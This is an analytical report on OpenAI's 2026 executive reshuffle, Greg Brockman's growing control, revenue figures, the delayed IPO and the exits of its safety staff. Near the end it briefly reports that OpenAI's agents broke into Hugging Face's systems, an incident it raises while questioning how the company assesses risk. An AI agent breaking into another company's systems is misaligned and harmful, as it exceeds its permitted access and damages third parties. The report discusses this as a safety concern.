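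A source told Forlini that Rajic had also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake. So within weeks, people Rajic had chosen were replacing a leadership team that had come largely from Salesforce. McCarthy's job was to help build up the sales team and expand sales to businesses, including overseas.

In November Brockman gained responsibility for communications too, when OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker from Uber as chief corporate affairs officer. She would report to him and start in early December. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global affairs, had run communications temporarily since January.

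Hazelbaker's job is broader than a normal communications chief's. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that it also covers the corporate brand, social media and partnerships (Constantin, 2026, *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*). Marketing had been under Kwon since April, so her appointment gave at least the corporate brand to someone who works for Brockman.

OpenAI also appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, that week. His experience is relevant to government work, but it is unclear how his role fits with Kwon's.

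### The line-up in December

By December Brockman ran products, sales, communications and much of OpenAI's infrastructure. Of April's three business leaders, only Friar and Kwon were still at the company, according to the latest reports on each. Those reports are several months old, so the table gives their dates.

| Duty | Who had it after the April memo | Latest known holder by December |
|---|---|---|
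| Simo's job as head of AGI Deployment | Simo, on leave | Nobody; Brockman, Friar and Kwon divided it in July |
| Product and the super app | Brockman, temporarily | Brockman, permanently since May |
| Sales and the other commercial teams | Dresser, under Simo | Rajic since August, in the organisation Brockman oversees |
| Finance and a share of business oversight | Friar | Friar, still finance chief in mid-August |
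| Government work and OpenAI for Countries | Kwon | Probably Kwon, who took on more duties in July |
| Marketing | Briggs, temporarily, under Kwon | Colin Fleming for business customers; unclear for consumers |
| Communications, which the memo did not cover | Lehane, temporarily | Hazelbaker, under Brockman, due to start in early December |
| Complex deals and investments, including DeployCo | Lightcap, under Altman | Unclear since Lightcap announced his exit in August |

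## How did the changes bear on OpenAI's revenue and planned IPO?

The reshuffle probably had little direct effect on OpenAI's revenue in 2026, and there is no good public evidence that it delayed the company's IPO. Annualized revenue rose from about $24 billion when Simo sent the April memo to about $50 billion at the end of November. Most of that growth came between July and September, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and GPT-6. The IPO slipped from late 2026 to 2027, apparently because investors were nervous and Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion.

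### Why investors care who runs a company

OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Investors in its IPO would therefore have to trust the managers who promise those profits, and managers who are new to their jobs are hard to judge.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company going public in the United States to name its executive officers in its prospectus, the document that tells investors what they are buying. Under Item 401 of Regulation S-K, the prospectus must give their ages, positions and work over the past five years. The company must also disclose what it pays its top executives, who can include up to two people who left during the year. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its prospectus may therefore show what Simo or Lightcap earned in 2026.

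Although a company doesn't need a chief operating officer, investors will want to know who is responsible for meeting the sales forecast. In April this was awkward to explain, because Dresser ran sales but reported to a boss who was on leave. By December Brockman ran both sales and products. That is easier to explain, but it makes OpenAI depend heavily on one person, which companies usually have to list among their risks.

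The finance chief matters more to an IPO than the operating chief. The finance chief, the chief executive and most of the board have to sign the registration statement, the SEC filing that contains the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the signers if the filing contains a serious false statement, so Friar, as finance chief, had a personal reason to want OpenAI's finances in order before it listed.

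### Money and hopes in April

OpenAI closed the largest funding round in its history on 31 March, three days before the April memo. Investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

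OpenAI would receive $35 billion of Amazon's investment only if it went public or reached a technological milestone. That was more than a quarter of the whole funding round, so OpenAI had a strong reason to list, apart from what it could raise from new shareholders.

OpenAI said it had revenue of $2 billion a month. Businesses supplied more than 40% of that, and the company expected them to provide as much as consumers by the end of the year.

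OpenAI had been hoping to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. In January, Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had begun informal talks with banks, hired new finance executives and wanted to list before Anthropic. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as being "0%" excited about running a public company, though he thought a listing had some advantages for OpenAI.

### Altman and Friar disagree

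Two days after the April memo, The Information reported that Altman and Friar disagreed about when to take OpenAI public. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*, Altman wanted to go public as soon as the fourth quarter, even though the company would spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash. Friar had told colleagues that the company might not be ready that year.

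Friar's main worries were that OpenAI was not organisationally ready for an IPO and that its slowing revenue growth might not support a plan to spend about $600 billion on servers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*. The reshuffle could only have added to the first worry, because a company that has just lost its operating chief and marketing chief has more to sort out before it lists. But she was already cautious in October 2025, six months before the memo, when Reuters reported that she was looking at a 2027 listing.

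The Information also reported that Altman had left Friar out of important financial meetings. Nusca (2026) pointed out in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* that she had reported to Simo instead of Altman since August 2025. This is an unusual arrangement for a finance chief, and it became stranger in April, when Simo went on leave while Friar was preparing OpenAI's accounts for the stock market.

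At the end of April, the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets earlier in the year and that Friar had warned colleagues about paying for future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous" in a statement to Reuters, according to *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026). Wedbush Securities analysts also strongly disagreed that growth was weakening.

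The denial is hard to assess, because two executives preparing an IPO could hardly have said publicly that OpenAI was short of money. But the Journal also reported, correctly, that ChatGPT had missed its target for users. It reached a billion weekly users about seven months late.

### From the June filing to a 2027 listing

OpenAI still went ahead with the first formal step towards an IPO, announcing on 8 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. This procedure lets a company answer the regulator's questions privately before it publishes its accounts. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI gave its reason for announcing the submission as "We expect it to leak". The company had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while".

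Within three weeks, a 2026 listing looked unlikely, though OpenAI had earlier been preparing to list as soon as the autumn. On 25 June, The New York Times reported that advisers had offered executives a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one. Altman called any reduction in the valuation a non-starter, according to Reuters.

Quartz (2026) described Altman's target as nearly $270 billion above OpenAI's latest valuation, but it used the $730 billion figure from before the new investment. The target was about 17% above the company's post-investment valuation of $852 billion.

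The advisers were worried about volatile technology stocks and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares after its IPO, according to The Decoder, which also mentioned OpenAI's heavy losses and stalled user numbers. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* also cited concerns about the stock market and growing losses. These reasons have little to do with who ran OpenAI. Friar got the year she had preferred, probably because of the price Altman wanted rather than because she had persuaded him.

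In July, PitchBook (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not committed to any date.

### The August share sale

In August, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at the same $852 billion valuation as in March. It had begun preparing the deal after the March round, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report.

OpenAI itself bought the shares in the August sale, so the price mostly reflects what it was willing to pay its own staff. In earlier sales, outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares, and the price they were willing to pay was some evidence of what the company was worth. The price had not fallen by August, but because OpenAI was the buyer, this is little evidence that investors were unworried by four months of executive changes.

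### How to read the revenue figures

OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion annualised. The company had not actually earned $24 billion, and would do so only if the next 12 months were as good as March.

OpenAI's own method is more complicated. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds its subscription income to a projection of a year's customer usage, based on recent use. A few busy weeks can therefore raise the figure a lot.

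Sales through partners cause even more confusion. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and keeps $40 (these numbers are invented). OpenAI can count the full $100 as gross revenue or the $60 it receives as net revenue.

The choice between gross and net revenue caused a scare in October. Reports in August had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $68 billion, but the company told prospective investors that it was approaching $50 billion. According to a source cited by Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, the earlier number included partners' gross revenue to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's, while the later one was net. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% on the day the lower figure was reported, although OpenAI's sales had not fallen. OpenAI told the same investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% in the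 third quarter, which means that the net figure was about $28 billion at the end of June.

### OpenAI beside Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was probably higher than OpenAI's before the reshuffle could have had any effect. On 6 April, The Information's *OpenAI’s Internal IPO Rift, SpaceX’s Uphill Starlink Mobile Battle, Tech’s Storytelling Boom* (2026) advertised a coming episode about Anthropic's "$30B Revenue Surge", presumably an annualised figure. OpenAI's revenue was at $24 billion.

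Actual third-quarter revenue gives a better comparison than projections. OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to Bloomberg figures in 杨's *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (2026). Anthropic took in about $17 billion, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese analysis of OpenAI's growth problems.

The Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still roughly $50 billion by early December. The company would not explain how it had calculated the figure, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

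| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the figures measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | $24 billion | $30 billion | Annualised; OpenAI's is $2 billion a month times 12 | OpenAI, The Information |
| July to August | $68 billion | $65 billion | Annualised; OpenAI's includes partners' gross revenue | Wheatley |
| July to September | $10 billion | About $17 billion | Revenue for the quarter | 杨, Huxiu |
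| End of September | About $50 billion | | Annualised, net | 杨, Wheatley |
| End of November | About $50 billion | | Annualised | Forlini |

Accounting may explain part of the third-quarter gap. If Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies gross and OpenAI counts them net, Anthropic's business is less than 1.7 times as large as OpenAI's. The two companies were about level on the August figures, which OpenAI's side had adjusted for this difference. But the explanation came from an anonymous source describing OpenAI's finances, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the larger number.

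### The position in December

According to Huxiu, the press reported in October that OpenAI was aiming for at least $70 billion in annualised revenue by December. That would have required revenue to grow another 40% in three months, but OpenAI was about 20% below its internal forecast for the end of November.

OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

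But OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, and new investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report. At the current rate of spending, $130 billion would last almost three years. The bigger worry was the company's commitment to spend about $750 billion on computing through the end of the decade. Friar had reportedly warned about this kind of cost in the spring.

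By then Anthropic had gone public ahead of OpenAI, raising $81 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. On 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price, implying a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. In June the two companies' valuations had been much closer, at $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

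Forlini thought Anthropic's share price could be a good sign for OpenAI because it showed that investors would still pay a lot for an AI company. OpenAI now planned to list in 2027, in the first half of the year according to Huxiu. The delay helps the new executives because Rajic will have run sales for at least several months before investors have to judge him.

### Did the reshuffle affect revenue?

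OpenAI's weak sales growth in the spring of 2026 probably began before the reshuffle. Annualised revenue rose from about $24 billion in March to $28 billion in June, which is slow by OpenAI's standards. Simo was on leave during those months and Dresser was taking over Lightcap's work, so any harm to sales from losing senior executives should have shown up first then. But the company had reportedly been missing its targets before the memo, while Simo and Lightcap were still in their old jobs.

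Revenue then grew 77% in the three months when management was least settled, as Simo, Lightcap and Dresser were all leaving. OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses more than doubled. The change of sales chief can't have done much harm that quarter, unless growth would otherwise have been faster.

The more likely cause was the release of new products, ChatGPT Work on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimated that annualised revenue rose 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, but only 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November. TickerTrends sells this kind of data, and its totals are several billion dollars above the reported ones, though both show the same slowdown.

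The reshuffle could have helped indirectly, if Brockman's reorganisation of the product teams got ChatGPT Work out sooner. But OpenAI would probably have released something similar under Simo.

The autumn slowdown is the best evidence that the changes hurt revenue after a delay. Large contracts take months to negotiate, so the loss of the sales team's leader in August might not have reduced sales until October or November. Rajic was also replacing other sales leaders during those months. However, the Journal reported that individuals as well as businesses had spent less than OpenAI expected, and individuals can subscribe to ChatGPT without dealing with a salesperson. Weak demand for the products would explain the whole shortfall, while trouble in the sales team would explain only the part that came from businesses.

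OpenAI's revenue had been flat since the end of September, at first probably because the initial rush for GPT-6 had worn off. The Journal's sources mostly blamed GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so it can explain at most the last two weeks of the plateau. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and it accounted for 5.9% of spending through APIs, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to Huxiu.

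Competition better explains the slowdown over the whole two months. Anthropic was already strong with business customers, and one early tester of GPT-6.2 still preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's new Neon model came out in late November, too late to have caused much of the slowdown.

Lower prices may also have played a part. If OpenAI halves the price of a task and customers run twice as many, its revenue stays the same. Testing this would require data on the prices each group of customers paid and how much work they ran, which OpenAI does not publish.

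Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of Brockman's management on sales from the effect of new products. He took over sales on the same day that OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, and replaced the sales chief less than a month before GPT-6. Nobody can know how the same products would have sold under Simo, Lightcap and Dresser. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts before it lists, which should at least show how much it earned in each period.

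## Was it misfortune, planned refocusing or a shift of power?

Illness explains why Simo and Rouch stepped back in April 2026, but not why Lightcap lost the operating job. OpenAI was already narrowing its business and probably wanted someone else to run operations. Brockman gained little permanent power from the April memo. He gained much more between May and August, as other executives left and he began to choose their replacements.

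### Reactions in April

Most early commentary was about the timing. Kerry Flynn, a media reporter at Axios, thought Simo, who had been prominent in OpenAI's public messaging and dealmaking, was leaving at a pivotal moment for both. Business Chief treated the memo as a strategic change and linked it to growing competition and the funding round three days earlier. Hinchliffe was the most sympathetic and saw the timing as a sad coincidence.

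Some OpenAI staff were more sceptical, though about Simo's power rather than her illness. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese article from July, relayed a report by The Information that some employees thought her arrival had shifted power from research to products, and perhaps from Altman to her. The article also cited unnamed sources who said she had missed meetings because of illness while OpenAI was urgently responding to Anthropic.

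### Two illnesses

OpenAI gave Simo's and Rouch's jobs to temporary stand-ins, which is roughly what it would have done if illness had been the only cause. But in that case it would also have left everyone else in place.

The coincidence is also smaller than it looks, because both women were ill well before April. Simo had had POTS since 2019, and Rouch had learned of her cancer around the end of 2024. Both had kept working and happened to stop at about the same time. Simo may also have simply put two pieces of news into one memo.

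Lightcap's move is much harder to explain this way. With Simo about to go on leave, he was the obvious person to keep the business running, since he had been chief operating officer for about four years and Dresser had been at OpenAI for only four months. OpenAI moved him out of that job anyway. Either it had decided on his move before it knew about Simo's leave, or it wanted the change enough to accept the extra disruption.

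### A planned narrowing of the company

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh supports this reading most clearly. In *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026), he described the changes as "a deliberate re-planting of responsibilities" that would turn a research lab into a revenue-focused company with one operator. Axios also reported in August that strategy explained the changes better than the usual turnover in AI. Brockman gave a similar explanation when he replaced Dresser, writing that the way OpenAI deployed its technology was "changing rapidly".

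If the refocusing was planned, there should be signs of it before April, and the people whose work no longer fitted the plan should have been among the first to go. Both are true of the product side. In March, Simo told staff to stop side quests and "nail productivity", especially for businesses. OpenAI then folded Kevin Weil's science team of about ten people into Codex, according to 智东西, and the team's research app, Prism, stopped being a separate product. Joanne Jang, who left the experimental group OpenAI Labs, had been working partly on hardware, another area that Simo was cutting back. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, objected to the narrower focus in his farewell letter, arguing that a research lab needs a variety of projects to do well in the long run.

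By August, Friar was telling investors that business customers had become a bigger part of OpenAI than consumers, according to Parekh. In that sense the refocusing seems to have worked.

Planned refocusing explains the changes in the top jobs less well. Simo had led the refocusing, so removing her can't have been its purpose. If OpenAI had a settled plan for its sales leadership, it also wouldn't have given Dresser most of the operating chief's job in April and then replaced her in August. Lightcap's move fits a bit better, because DeployCo was meant to win business customers. But he was already negotiating that deal as operating chief, so OpenAI could have kept him on it without taking away his other work.

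Hayden Field suggested a financial motive in The Verge's interview, saying a company can improve its accounts before an IPO by not replacing expensive executives. This was probably a minor consideration at most. If five executives each cost $20 million a year in cash (an invented figure), not replacing them would save OpenAI $100 million, or about 0.2% of the $45 billion in cash it expected to use up in 2026. OpenAI also hired a new sales chief straight away.

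### Poor performance

The claim that OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders comes from one unnamed source, whom Axios quoted in August without giving any examples. A supporter of the new leadership would have had a reason to say this about the old leaders.

Lightcap was chief operating officer when OpenAI reportedly missed its revenue targets early in 2026, which is some evidence that the missed targets may have contributed to his change of role. But Simo and Dresser shared responsibility for revenue, and OpenAI kept him on DeployCo.

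Dresser's case is nearly the reverse, since sales to businesses grew quickly under her. Even The Information, which reported that Brockman had told her to leave, wrote that OpenAI had seen "promising growth".

No source has offered evidence that Simo or Rouch performed poorly. OpenAI kept Simo as an adviser, which would be strange if it had just removed her for poor work.

### Brockman's growing control

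Field thought Brockman had gained the most from the departures, but she said he had no "master plan" and had filled gaps as they appeared.

The April changes support her view. If Brockman had arranged them to gain power, he would probably have ended up with Lightcap's job. Instead, most of that job went to Dresser, and Brockman got product only until Simo came back. Field also said that Rouch's exit had given him little extra power.

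The evidence from the following months is stronger. Brockman's product job became permanent in May, and he took over sales in July. In August he told Dresser to leave, the first time in this series of changes that he had created a vacancy himself. He also promoted Joy Jiao to head of life sciences, and Axios reported that he was building his own team of leaders.

At least one change doesn't fit the idea that Brockman was trying to control everything personally. Chris Malone, who ran OpenAI's data centres, used to report directly to him. OpenAI then put the infrastructure team under a vice-president, Sachin Katti. Brockman still oversaw infrastructure, but with another manager between him and the data centres. Malone left in August. According to a TechCrunch analysis, which Internetua published in Ukrainian, it was unsurprising that a senior executive would leave after suddenly dropping several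 levels.

OpenAI had also concentrated power in one deputy before. Hinchliffe wrote that two-thirds of the organisation had reported up to Simo. Since 2025, Altman had wanted someone else to run most of the company day to day, and Brockman was the second person to do so. The main difference was that Brockman also controlled the computing power his products needed, which Simo never did.

### Is it good for OpenAI?

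Brockman's supporters have a reasonable case. Parekh thought OpenAI would make decisions faster with fewer layers of management. Field described Brockman as a respected engineer who gets things done, and said investors might be thrilled to have him in charge. TechCrunch added that he had helped build Stripe's business, useful experience for a company that needed more revenue and lower costs. One of Axios's sources called him "a founder in founder mode", a Silicon Valley phrase for founders who get involved in the details instead of leaving them to managers.

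His record as a manager is more mixed. TechCrunch cited Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which described him as a disruptive presence after 2019, when he gave up most of his management duties. According to the book, he contributed a lot to projects such as GPT-4 but also stirred up internal rivalries that helped lead to Altman's brief removal in 2023.

Field expected trouble over computing power in particular, because researchers and product teams both want more of it than OpenAI has. One person can settle these arguments quickly. But if Brockman favours the wrong product, only Altman can overrule him, and Altman has been trying to spend less time on such decisions.

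Brockman's politics may also cause problems. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Donald Trump. Field thought the donation would help OpenAI with the government but anger many of its employees. Altman had said that Brockman donated in a personal capacity, but that distinction is harder to maintain when the donor runs the company from day to day.

### Brockman's reply in August

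The departures of Lightcap and Dresser in the same week brought sharper criticism. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that investors were worried and that some blamed a "pressure cooker" culture. 乐天's *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (2026) gave a milder account, in which an investor said that OpenAI's backers were surprised by Dresser's exit but saw the upheaval as part of the company's fast pace.

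乐天 also quoted Kevin McCormick, founder of the AI startup SignAudit.AI, who saw the exits as a huge warning sign just before an IPO. He said Dresser had probably given up a lot of money by leaving within a year, and that it would look bad for OpenAI if her next employer didn't make up for it. This would be a good argument if she had chosen to leave, but if Brockman told her to go, the money she lost isn't evidence of how confident she was in OpenAI.

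Brockman told CNBC on 17 August that the departures were not unusual, and that "every departure gets scrutinized" because OpenAI is so much in the spotlight, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He added that the company had had different leaders in different periods, but "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", and that this resilience and diversity made it stronger.

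He is probably right about the scrutiny, since few companies' heads of data centres make international news when they leave. This makes news coverage a poor way to measure OpenAI's turnover, but it doesn't show that the turnover is normal.

The remark about constants is only loosely true. Altman and Brockman were both briefly out of the company in 2023. When the technology chief, Mira Murati, announced her departure in September 2024, *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) used an old picture of four OpenAI leaders to show how few remained. Altman was the only one still at work, because Brockman was on sabbatical.

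The Next Web took the remark to mean that two people were taking over the power everyone else had given up. Field thought Brockman said it mostly because he had to, since constant reorganisation unsettles staff and makes them less productive. She partly agreed with him, though, because losing Altman or Brockman would have hurt OpenAI more than losing anyone else. She was also less worried about people who left after eight months, as Dresser did, than about Lightcap, who had been there for eight years.

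### How many senior people left in 2026?

At least 20 senior people left their jobs at OpenAI between January and August 2026. This total combines the names given by The Verge, Axios, 智东西, TechCrunch and Forlini, and adds Hannah Wong, the communications chief, and Kaylin Voss, the head of sales in the Americas.

| Time in 2026 | Business and general management | Products and infrastructure | Safety and ethics |
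|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hannah Wong | | |
| April | Kate Rouch | Bill Peebles, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani, Anuj Saharan | |
| Between April and mid-July | | Joanne Jang, Clive Chan | |
| June | Barret Zoph | | |
| July | Fidji Simo | | Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal |
| August | Brad Lightcap, Denise Dresser, Kaylin Voss | Chris Malone | Chloé Bakalar (reported that month) |

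Published totals of departures differ mainly because journalists count different people. The Verge and Axios each named seven people in August, but only Simo, Lightcap and Dresser were on both lists. The Verge also named Rouch and three product leaders, while the other four on Axios's list worked on safety and ethics. 智东西 had counted at least 11 departures by 13 July, because it included three leaders of the Stargate data-centre project who went to Meta, and Chan, an early member of OpenAI's chip team. TechCrunch put the total at more than a dozen in late August.

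The count also depends on what "left" means. Simo still advises OpenAI, and Rouch may still be an employee on leave, so excluding them leaves 18 people who have definitely gone. Counting only top business executives gives five: Wong, Rouch, Simo, Lightcap and Dresser.

None of these totals shows whether OpenAI loses leaders unusually fast, because nobody has published a matching count for Anthropic, Google or Meta. A comparison would also need to account for how many leaders each company has. If OpenAI had 100 people at these levels and lost 20, while a rival had 40 and lost ten, the rival would have lost a larger share of its leaders (25% versus 20%) despite having half as many departures.

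In one of the few comparisons with the rest of the industry, Forlini noted that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in the same week that Lightcap announced his exit. This is an important case, but only one. People who study technology IPOs told Field that some leadership changes are normal before an IPO, but that so many in such a short time were unusual. Their opinion is better evidence than the number of changes alone, though they gave no figures.

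### The safety exits

Four people who worked on safety or ethics also left OpenAI in the summer, for reasons that seem to have little to do with the April memo.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in early July that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reported that his exit followed a reorganisation to bring safety and research closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

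Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, left the same month after nearly nine years. He had earlier led a "mission alignment" team, and according to 智东西 he wanted to continue working on AI safety outside the leading AI companies. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year at OpenAI, which had not announced her departure.

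News reports often mention these exits alongside those of the business executives. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) did so on the day Lightcap announced his departure, but did not suggest a common cause. Axios discussed the two groups separately. None of these reports links the four exits to the April changes.

OpenAI was also losing safety staff long before April 2026. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained in August 2024. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up" as the company focused more on products.

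Altman's decision in March to stop overseeing the safety team directly is the spring 2026 change most likely to have contributed to the safety exits, if any did. It could have made it easier for Chen to merge safety with research in July. This is an inference from the order of events, and Heidecke may have had other reasons for leaving.

In November, The Information reported that Brockman was pushing OpenAI towards cybersecurity and, in the words of its headline, "a Showdown Over AI Safety".

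The Next Web had raised a related concern in August. At the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and divided the work among other teams. About two weeks later, Brockman wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. He was referring to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web asked who now assessed such risks and whether that person could stop a launch, though it did not claim that closing the team had caused the mistake.

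This is probably the most serious worry about Brockman's position, since he is responsible for both releasing products and selling them. Chen's July reorganisation offers some protection, because it put the safety teams under Glaese, on the research side. If she and Brockman disagreed about a launch, the decision would presumably go to Altman.
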